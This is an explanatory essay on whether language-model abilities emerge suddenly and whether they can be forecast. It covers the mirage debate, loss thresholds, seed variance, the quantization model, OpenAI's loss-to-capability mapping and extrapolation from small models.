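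They also examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the jumps Wei had identified in it came from just two ways of scoring: an exact match with the right answer, and a multiple-choice grade of 0 or 1. That share is weaker evidence if most of the tests use one of those two scores anyway. Stronger evidence came from rescoring several multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the right value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), and the jumps disappeared.

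Schaeffer and colleagues also produced a sudden jump with autoencoders, which are networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it. The error in the rebuilt pictures falls gradually as the network grows. But when the researchers counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild pictures appeared suddenly.

This is strong evidence that scoring can create a jump, but it doesn't show that scoring creates every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have real emergent abilities.

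Sudden jumps on multiple-choice tests are harder to explain by the all-or-nothing grading of each question. On a question with two options, the grade flips from 0 to 1 when the probability the model gives the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51. But a test score averages hundreds of questions, and if their grades flipped at different model sizes, the average would rise gradually. A sudden rise in the average means that many grades flipped at about the same model size, which the grading rule doesn't explain.

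### A user who needs all 20 steps

A partly correct answer is often of little use to the person using the model. A program with one wrong line may not run. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, made this reply to the sceptics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 and wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but credit for being close is a poor measure of whether the model can add.

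The mirage argument could still help forecasters, because they can extrapolate a smooth measure. Suppose a forecaster has tested two models on the 20-step task, found step accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90, and expects the surprise per step to halve again in the next model. They would predict a success rate of about 35%, close to the true 36%. A forecaster with only the overall scores, 1% and 12%, could add another 11 points and get 23%, which is too low, or assume another tenfold rise and get more than 100%.

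However, the first forecaster had to know what the steps were. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach can measure the height, but Barak argues that for many real tasks, especially ones that involve reasoning, we may not know how to divide the task into predictable parts before somebody has solved it. In that case, we couldn't tell which tasks the next model can do even from an exact forecast of its loss.

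The computer scientist Tianshi Li made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine (2024), that the mirage paper doesn't predict when a jump will come or which scores will show it, so the jumps remain unpredictable in practice. When Wei wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could use a smooth measure to predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. By contrast, he said, OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, but other behaviours are unpredictable even from a model with half the compute.

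It is also easier to find a smooth measure after seeing the results than to choose one beforehand. But the measures Schaeffer and colleagues used are ordinary. Glenn Brier proposed one of them, the Brier score, in 1950, and a tester could easily think of giving partial credit without having seen any jumps.

A few curves bend sharply whichever measure is used. Wei points to a task in the 2022 paper, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink. He also cites chain-of-thought prompting, which makes small models perform worse and large models perform much better. Strict scoring could hide a small benefit, but it doesn't explain why a technique goes from harmful to helpful as models grow.

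Surveys of the field haven't settled what counts as emergent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether the term still applies to an ability that jumps under a right-or-wrong score but improves smoothly under a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) sensibly points out that a score's meaning for mastery of the task matters, as well as its mathematical form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested. For a forecaster, whether an ability is called emergent matters less than whether the finer score is available before the large model is.

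### Tasks that stay at chance under finer scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which even a fine-grained score shows no progress in small models. If scoring created the jumps on these tasks, that score should show progress.

Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, compared models by pretraining loss because size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Meta's LLaMA-13B, for instance, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it had trained on more and better-filtered text. The team trained 31 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. The other 28 had up to 6 billion parameters and shorter training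 runs.

On 12 sets of test questions, models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Scores on eight of the sets improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

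Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, began to improve earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. On a test with four options, each right equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, though neither model's answer depends on the question. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence that a model has learned something about the questions, and the models didn't score that low until the loss fell below 2.2.

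They make the same criticism of Schaeffer and colleagues' test with the Brier score. They estimate that only the largest model did better than chance on the four tasks where the jumps had supposedly disappeared. This estimate is less certain than their own measurements because they had to guess how the published scores were normalised.

The evidence that models cross a threshold comes from only three training runs, because none of the 28 shorter runs got clearly above chance on the four difficult tasks. The continuous scores cover the two exams but not the mathematics. A loss of 2.2 also isn't comparable across models that were trained on different data or that split text into tokens differently.

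Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually, not suddenly, beyond the threshold. Even so, nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the flat part of the curve before it. Schaeffer and colleagues treat sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties of emergence, but this rise was unpredictable without being sharp.

More recent work has found comparable thresholds in small networks. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) examines transformers that learn to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Models of different sizes gained one recall ability at a loss of about 0.065 and another at a little over 0.1, although the larger models gained them after fewer training examples. In one comparison the smallest model was an exception. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that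 several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, and concludes that the models really did reorganise. Neither paper measured a jump in a large model, but their results make genuine jumps there more plausible.

### The same model, trained 200 times

Most scaling curves have only one model at each size because training is expensive, so chance could produce or hide a jump. The random seed is a number that determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models that differed only in their seeds.

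Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each size of network with 200 random seeds. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well on the longer sums and a group that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone with only one run at each size would probably see something close to the most common result, so their curve would jump even though the odds of success had changed slowly.

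Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss at its worst token, which is a continuous measure. The runs still fell into two groups, so the choice of scoring method doesn't explain the split.

Training full-sized language models dozens of times would have cost too much. Instead they took two of the Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this with 80 seeds for each mixture:

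- With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs of the smaller model got close to 0% on MMLU, because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format.
- With 10%, the runs split. Some stayed near 0%, while others reached 25% (the level of guessing) or more.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs got to around 25% or above.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so in every run with only 10%. Across runs, the loss on MMLU answers also split into groups, while the overall training loss formed a single smooth hump. Two runs could therefore have similar training loss, which is what scaling laws predict, and still differ in whether they could answer a multiple-choice question at all.

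This suggests another explanation for part of what Du and colleagues saw. Scores on the two exams may have risen above chance when the models learned to answer with the letter of an option, rather than when they acquired the knowledge. But this probably isn't the full explanation, because in the same data RACE, a reading test with much the same format, improved from the beginning, and GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice, started improving at the same loss as the exams.

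Zhao and colleagues found similar splits when they trained small models to turn statements into questions ("My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?"). The training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order, so the researchers used new sentences to test which rule each model had learned. Most three-layer models scored about 70% and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, so their average would describe hardly any of them.

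When an ability appears with some random seeds but not others, a single training run shows only one possible outcome. Suppose an ability has a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of appearing at five successive model sizes, and a company trains one model of each size. The chance that the ability first appears at the smallest size is 10%. For the next four sizes it is 27%, 32%, 22% and 9%, and there is a 1% chance that it never appears. A second company following the same recipe could easily find that the ability first appears at a different size. The best possible forecast here is a probability for each size, and one run at each size isn't enough to estimate it.

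Failure at a given size is also weak evidence that models of that size can't learn the ability. In the addition experiments, networks with one layer never learned the longer sums, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, though most runs still failed. So the threshold was real, but anyone who relied on single runs would have placed it too high.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) contains a cleaner example, a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. The paper presents this as a counterexample to the mirage argument, and it is a good one, because changing the score cannot make up for missing layers. But it doesn't support the claim that jumps are unpredictable, since anyone who knows how many layers the task needs can predict which networks will fail.

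Nobody knows how much luck matters at the frontier, because nobody trains a frontier model 80 times. The larger networks in these experiments were generally more reliable, which suggests that luck matters most for abilities a model has just become big enough to learn. Those are also the abilities people most want to forecast.

### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

A smooth loss does not rule out sudden abilities, because many small jumps can average out. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out the mathematics in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a network learns separate pieces, such as facts or small procedures, each of which it either has or lacks. They call these pieces quanta, but we will call them skills.

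Rank the skills by how often they help to predict a token, with the most useful first. Assume that the share of tokens that depend on skill k is

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / Z

where α is a positive constant and Z is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. If α were 1, skill 2 would matter a quarter as often as skill 1, and skill 10 a hundredth as often.

Next, assume that each token depends on exactly one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. A network learns the skills in order of frequency, since the frequent ones reduce the loss most. After it has learned n of them, the average loss is

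L(n) = a × (p₁ + … + pₙ) + b × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

Because the shares add up to 1, this is the same as

L(n) = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum on the right is the share of tokens whose skill the network still lacks. For large n it is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1) / Z from n to infinity, which is n^−α / (αZ). So

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) / (αZ) × n^−α

The part of the loss that training can still remove falls smoothly with the number of skills learned, n, as the power law n^−α. If every skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C skills, so its removable loss falls as N^−α, the form of the scaling laws that researchers measure. But on a task that needs skill r, the network fails until n reaches r, when N passes r × C, and succeeds from then on.

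Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models. At that value, the 1,000th skill matters for roughly one token in 22,000, so learning it barely lowers the average loss. Going from 1,000 skills to 2,000 reduces the removable loss by less than 6%, yet it could let the model do as many as 1,000 more tasks if each needed a different one of the new skills.

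Tasks that improve gradually fit the model too. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics and call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on many. Performance on a task that draws on skills from across the ranking improves a little whenever the network learns one of them, but it jumps if the skills lie close together.

#### Which parts have been tested

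The mechanism works on artificial data. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd or even. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Loss fell faster with the number of training steps than the theory predicts, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29, because the networks learned many of the puzzles sooner than expected. The experiment also cannot show that language is built from separate skills with power-law frequencies, because the experimenters put both into the data themselves.

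Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of real text. The loss dropped abruptly at one model size on some tokens, but on most it fell at several sizes. That fits their theory if predicting most tokens depends on several skills, but they concede that it might be simpler to assume a smooth process with no separate skills. They had only one run at each size, and they warn that the abrupt drops could be noise. The later work on random seeds makes that warning more serious.

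The test of the skills' frequencies is weaker. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by how similarly they would change the model's parameters in training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the paper's artificial puzzles, where the exponent was known to be −1.4, the method gave −1.1, so it is too inaccurate to confirm much.

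*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) applies the same model to AlphaZero, a game-playing system, and finds that the frequencies of board positions in Connect Four and Pentago follow a power law. This supports the assumption about frequencies in a setting other than language, but it doesn't test the riskiest assumption, that everything a network learns comes in separate pieces.

The theory also treats skills as independent, but a real skill may require others first. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* discusses work by Lu and colleagues, who argue that supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) combined with memory and knowledge of language. If many tasks depend on one shared skill, they should all start improving together, as the four difficult tasks of Du and colleagues did. All four had examples in the prompt,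 but so did four of the eight tasks that improved from the beginning, so a lack of in-context learning can't be the only thing that delayed improvement on the difficult tasks.

If the theory is right, researchers could forecast the scale at which a skill should appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text and working out its place in the ranking. Nobody can do this yet for an ability such as finding flaws in software, because it would require listing the skills involved and counting the places in trillions of tokens where each one helps.

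### Which abilities, and when?

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's loss on unseen data falls as a power law of compute, and the strong one is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. The weak hypothesis is testable, since the loss might stop falling, but it is uninteresting by itself because people care about loss only for what it implies about abilities. The strong hypothesis is interesting, but they argue that nobody could refute it. It doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or at what scale, so if a new model has none, a believer can always say that the next one will have some.

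They compare this with cognitive science, where researchers also call some abilities emergent. Cognitive scientists start from abilities that humans are known to have and propose competing explanations, which experiments can count against. They add that even a specific prediction would need a good test, and that we don't know which tests measure a real mental ability in a machine and which only resemble tests that measure one in people. They also find Wei and colleagues' definition too broad, because language would count as emergent in every child, since children begin with single syllables and take years to reach conversation.

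The objection is right about the bare forecast that new abilities will emerge. A forecaster could make it testable by naming tasks and a scale. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models were still at chance, and called them prime candidates for future emergence, but they gave no scale. They could have been proved wrong if they had predicted that models would beat chance on at least half of those tasks by 10²⁵ training operations.

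The objection that a claim can't be falsified has less force against the other claims in the dispute. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition is documented. Du and colleagues' threshold is falsifiable for models with their training data and architecture, because one such model that did well on GSM8K at a loss of 2.5 would refute it. The claim that nobody can foresee the jumps is also falsifiable. If someone correctly predicted both the ability and the scale more often than chance, that would be evidence against it.

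## Does training loss tell us which abilities come next?

In late 2021 Yudkowsky debated takeoff speeds with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI. They disagreed about whether AI will change the world abruptly or gradually. Christiano expected gradual change and thought GPT-3 fitted his view much better than Yudkowsky's. In the discussion that followed, several people argued about whether anyone could have predicted GPT-3 from a chart of training loss.

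Matthew Barnett, who wrote questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, posted a chart of language models' loss on the Penn Treebank, a standard test text. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but he thought ordinary progress would have reached the same loss within a year or two. He called GPT-3's result a discontinuity, though not a very shocking one.

Gwern Branwen argued that a forecast of training loss is a precise answer to the wrong question. Researchers often report loss on the Penn Treebank in bits per character, but Gwern argued that these scores don't explain why a model at 0.80 is useful, while one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. OpenAI's staff may have had faith in scaling, but in 2015 they could not have said that interesting behaviour would start at around a billion parameters. Gwern imagined asking a forecaster who has only the loss chart when models will learn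 a task from a few examples, at what loss one could break into computers and escape onto the internet, which ability comes next, and how much money a further 0.01 drop in loss will bring in. The forecaster can only extend the line and say how much computing time it will take to reach a given loss.

Gwern suspected that the loss curve was smooth because it averaged hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs. Michaud and colleagues later expressed much the same idea mathematically.

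Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern, and said this was partly why he had trouble finding bets to make with Christiano. He cared about a smooth loss curve only as far as it had a known connection to questions like those in the interview. If we had watched AI develop on a few other planets, we might know where on the curve each ability appears, and could then use the trend to predict when it would arrive.

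Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or any benchmark then in use. If Yudkowsky thought those were the wrong things to measure, he could propose others. Barnett added that researchers study how loss relates to particular tasks. In one Google paper about a chatbot, perplexity had a nearly linear relationship with how sensible and specific people found the replies. Barnett accepted that some abilities, possibly including arithmetic, might jump while loss fell smoothly, but he expected such cases to be much harder to find. He said anyone who disagreed could pick something easy to measure and predict a jump in it. Another participant asked Yudkowsky to name a jump that Christiano didn't expect, and to bet on it.

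Someone who believes that nobody can tell where the next jump will be can't bet on its location without giving up the belief. It is still reasonable to ask them for a bet on how common jumps are, for example that at least 10 of 50 chosen benchmarks will rise by more than 30 points between one generation of models and the next. Nobody in the exchange proposed such a bet.

Christiano's offer also addresses a slightly different question, because forecasting a benchmark from its own past scores doesn't require knowing how the benchmark relates to loss. This method works best once the scores have started to move. Revenue is also hard to forecast at the start. Barnett accepted that every new product goes abruptly from no revenue to some, but thought this unimportant because growth is usually smooth afterwards. However, someone trying to foresee the first useful language model needs to predict that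 abrupt start.

One participant described the kind of forecast that would have satisfied the sceptics, using the Elo ratings of Go programs. A player who is d points ahead of an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game. Suppose a program is 400 points below the best professionals and gains 100 points a year. It should win about 9% of its games against them now, 24% in two years, 50% in four and 91% in eight. The forecaster can predict the change from usually losing to usually winning because the professionals' rating is already on the chart. No equivalent line on a chart of loss marks the level at which a model can hack a computer.

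Someone else defended the chart by comparing it with Moore's law. Nobody could have predicted the iPhone from the density of transistors on a chip, but people who trusted the trend were right that computing would become very cheap and that more surprises were coming. The comparison is a good argument for using loss to predict whether progress will continue, but it also supports Gwern's point that we can't use loss to predict which abilities will appear.

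### Four points on OpenAI's scale

Five years later, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on code from its internal codebase that it had held back from training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, matched some of the loss levels to abilities. For those levels, the table also gives e^(−loss), which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the correct next tokens, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

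| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot name |

He also says that new cybersecurity abilities emerged once training loss fell below 0.8. This partly answers Gwern's question about breaking into computers, but the answer came after the models could already do it.

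A rise from 37% to 47% per token compounds over a passage. A passage of 100 tokens has a total surprise of 99 at a loss of 0.99, and 76 at a loss of 0.76, so the better model gives the whole passage e²³, or about ten billion, times the probability. A model's abilities could change a lot between those two losses. But we can't tell from the loss which parts of the code became easier to predict, or what else a model can do once it predicts them.

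The mathematics result is the best evidence in the post because OpenAI was already using the test before the jump, and did not go looking for something its new model happened to be good at. It had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to questions that some of its researchers had long thought about began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki, who used to work in or near mathematics, found the experience "deeply surreal".

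Still, this was one upgrade at one company. The new model may also have differed from the old one in its post-training, its tools and how long it could work on a problem. Even if lower loss produced the ability, the ability could have appeared at any loss between the previous model's and 0.76. OpenAI knows only the loss at which it first saw the ability, which depends partly on how far apart its models were in loss.

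Pachocki argues that deep learning research could change as suddenly as mathematics did, with a rapid series of improvements to pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027. He gives a field and a rough date, so his forecast is more useful than just expecting something to happen below 0.70 on the loss scale. But he bases it on an analogy with mathematics, not on loss, and he notes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics, where checking a proof doesn't require a training run.

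### Seven times faster

The loss of OpenAI's models has recently been falling much faster than before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, plotted the figures against the models' release dates. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to the points, with the slope changing in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes one unreleased internal model.

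The forecast of when OpenAI will reach the next window depends heavily on which of three reasonable slopes we extrapolate from the same chart. Going from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the window, would take a little over five months at the recent rate and more than three years at the earlier one. At the average rate from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, very roughly 0.06 a year, it would take about 14 months.

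In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the bend has a mundane explanation that METR should have included. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In roughly March 2026, it produced a model known as Spud, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Fixing the problems also let OpenAI use computing power that it hadn't been able to turn into better pretrained models. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim to know that it is what happened.

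Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI automating the work.

The older figures also fit gw's explanation. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, with a loss about 0.08 below GPT-3.5's. Measured by release dates, that is a steeper fall than the one in 2026, though release dates are a poor guide to when a company trained a model, so this slope is also unreliable. The slow rate of 0.022 a year is therefore an average of one large drop and a long stall over three years. "Seven times faster" is a fair description of the fitted lines, but some of the contrast comes from the stall.

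If the 2026 slope reflects a backlog, it is a bad basis for forecasting 2027, because a company can clear a backlog only once. If it reflects a lasting improvement in how OpenAI does research, the slope could continue or get steeper. We can't tell which is true from thirteen points from one company. Either way, we couldn't use the slope to predict what the models will be able to do.

### The same loss with different abilities

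From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed, apart from a dip with the larger GPT-4.5. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared during those years, though anyone forecasting from loss would have expected little progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI with a loss curve for Anthropic's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), gives the figures from his comparison. The scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

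| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. If loss accounted for that whole difference, then at the same rate, o3's loss would account for less than one point of its 22-point lead over GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that lead to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

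If loss alone determined capability, GPT-4.5 would be the most capable model in the table, but it comes third. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. IT之家 notes that GPT-4.5 would reach such a limit before the more capable o3.

The stall in loss overlapped with a speed-up in abilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A separate Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found a speed-up in three of four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, possibly because developers had not been training for conditions like those. If so, which abilities come next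 depends partly on which ones developers choose to train, and a forecaster could learn that by asking them.

Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning adds a great deal of capability without lowering perplexity. He suggests that later training only draws out what pretraining created, in which case o3 and GPT-4o could have started with about the same potential and o3 realised more of it. He may well be right, but a forecaster would then need to know how much potential a given loss provides and how much of it later training will reach, and neither can be read from the loss curve. The latent ability to reason at length was apparently present at a loss of about 0.90, yet few people looking at GPT-4's loss would have guessed how far that ability could be developed.

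### What changes the number besides the model

Loss per token depends on how text is split into tokens. From GPT-4o onwards, OpenAI has used a larger vocabulary of tokens than the one it used for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token is harder to predict on average. If the new vocabulary split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI has not corrected for the new vocabulary, GPT-4o could be a better predictor than its loss of 0.904 suggests, and the switch could explain part of the apparent stall.

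There is a standard remedy, which is to divide the total surprise by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = total surprise / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Loss can be measured per byte instead of per token, since the number of bytes in a text stays the same however a model splits it. This would make the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4o comparable, but it wouldn't explain the gap in abilities between GPT-4o and o3 if both use the same tokens.

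The choice of text used to measure loss also matters. Pachocki explains that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on so little code that their loss on code would be a poor measure of their general abilities. Recent models could have a milder form of this problem. If OpenAI added a large amount of high-quality code to its training data in 2026, loss on its codebase would fall by more than loss on text about history or medicine.

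*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates how much of the progress from 2019 to 2025 came from better data and how much from better models. Patel and Han trained small models with many combinations of public data and public training recipes from different years. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of using loss, because loss on one fixed text would have favoured whichever data resembled it. Better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3, so the balance may be different at the frontier. If it is similar, most progress in pretraining comes from changes in data, which also make loss on a fixed text hard to compare.

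OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. An artefact probably doesn't explain all of the fall in 2026, since OpenAI's models also became far better at mathematics that year. But it could explain some of it, and a forecast that depends on the difference between 0.76 and 0.70 is sensitive to fairly small errors. Publishing the same curve for several kinds of text would be a good check.

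Nobody knows how low the loss can go, either. Every text contains some details that even a perfect reader couldn't predict, such as the arbitrary name a programmer gives to a variable, and these set a floor on the loss. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 15% of the loss that can still be removed. If it's 0.6, the same fall removes 44%, and if it's 0.7, no model will ever reach 0.69. Pachocki expects smaller and smaller gains in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, equal drops in loss don't bring equal gains in ability, so we can't use the gap between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76 to predict how much will change by 0.69.

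### What a second company can learn from the first

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base has a loss of 0.819 on a test set that OpenAI let Microsoft use. That is close to the loss of the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies split text into tokens the same way, so the two losses are directly comparable.

Results from a second developer would be the closest we can get to evidence from Yudkowsky's other planets. Pachocki's thresholds all come from one series of models, in which nearly everything else improved as loss fell. If Microsoft trained a model to a loss of 0.76 on its own data, gave it comparable post-training and found that it could also solve open problems in mathematics, that would be much better evidence that loss is what matters. If the model couldn't solve them, that would suggest that the threshold depends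 on OpenAI's data or later training. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss get about equal scores, but they trained all their models on the same mixture of text.

The test would have to come before anyone has much reason to manipulate the loss. According to IT之家, Kaplan warns that loss becomes easier to manipulate once it serves as a target. A developer who wanted a low loss on OpenAI's code could train on more code like it. A developer who wanted to stay above an agreed limit could train on less of it and put the effort into reinforcement learning.

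Finding a correlation between loss and abilities afterwards is more useful to companies behind the frontier than to the company in front. Microsoft can look up what OpenAI's models could do at a loss of 0.76 and prepare for similar abilities, including in cybersecurity, though that forecast could be wrong. OpenAI can fit a curve through its earlier models to estimate when it will reach 0.69, but it can't look up what a model can do at that loss because no model has reached it yet.

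Pachocki's expectation about losses from 0.68 to 0.70 has the weakness that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found in the strong scaling hypothesis. He gives the scale, which is more than most people have done, but "further transformative capabilities" could describe almost any impressive result. He could fix this before the model exists by listing, for example, 100 tasks that no current model can do and the probability that the first model below 0.70 will do each one. He would also have to specify the amount of post-training and the time allowed per task, since o3 showed how much those can add at the same loss. If, across several such lists, the models could do about 30% of the tasks he had rated at around 30%, we could start to answer Gwern's questions with the scale.

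## Can experiments on smaller models forecast a larger model's abilities?

To try to forecast a larger model's abilities before building it, a developer can train a series of much smaller models with the same recipe, test them, and extend the trend.

### Two fits and an extrapolation

The usual method goes from compute to loss, and then from loss to accuracy. Researchers train several small models with different amounts of compute, C, and record each one's loss, L, and its accuracy on a task. They fit a scaling law to the losses:

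L = F + A × C^−α

F is the floor below which loss can't fall, and A and α are constants that they adjust to match the data. They then fit an S-shaped curve that relates loss to accuracy. On a test with four options, where guessing gets 25%, the curve could be

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(k × (L − m)))

where m is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between guessing and perfect, and k sets how steep the curve is. To forecast a larger model, they put its compute into the scaling law and put the resulting loss into the S-curve.

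Suppose the floor is 1.00 and the loss above it falls by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute. Two researchers have tested the same three small models. Both set k to 20, but one estimates m at 1.50 and the other at 1.45.

| Compute | Loss | Accuracy if m = 1.50 | Accuracy if m = 1.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tested) | 2.00 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 (tested) | 1.80 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 (tested) | 1.64 | 29% | 27% |
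| 1,000 (forecast) | 1.51 | 59% | 42% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.41 | 89% | 77% |

The two researchers' curves never differ by more than three points on the models they have tested. A test of 500 questions has a standard error of about two points at these scores, so the results can't show which researcher is right. Yet their forecasts for the next model differ by more than 15 points.

Errors in the scaling law grow in the same way. At the steepest point of this S-curve, accuracy changes by 0.75 × k/4, or 3.75, for each unit of loss, so an error of 0.02 in the loss forecast shifts the accuracy forecast by 7.5 percentage points. On the flat parts of the curve, the same error barely changes the accuracy forecast. The method is therefore least reliable over the range where the model is gaining the ability, which is the range people most want to forecast.

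### GPT-4's coding scores

The best-known successful forecast of this kind is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that staff registered their predictions before training finished, using only information from before it began. They fitted a power law relating compute directly to the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of a model's attempts that work), without predicting loss first. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) put the gap in compute that the forecast spanned at 1,000-fold.

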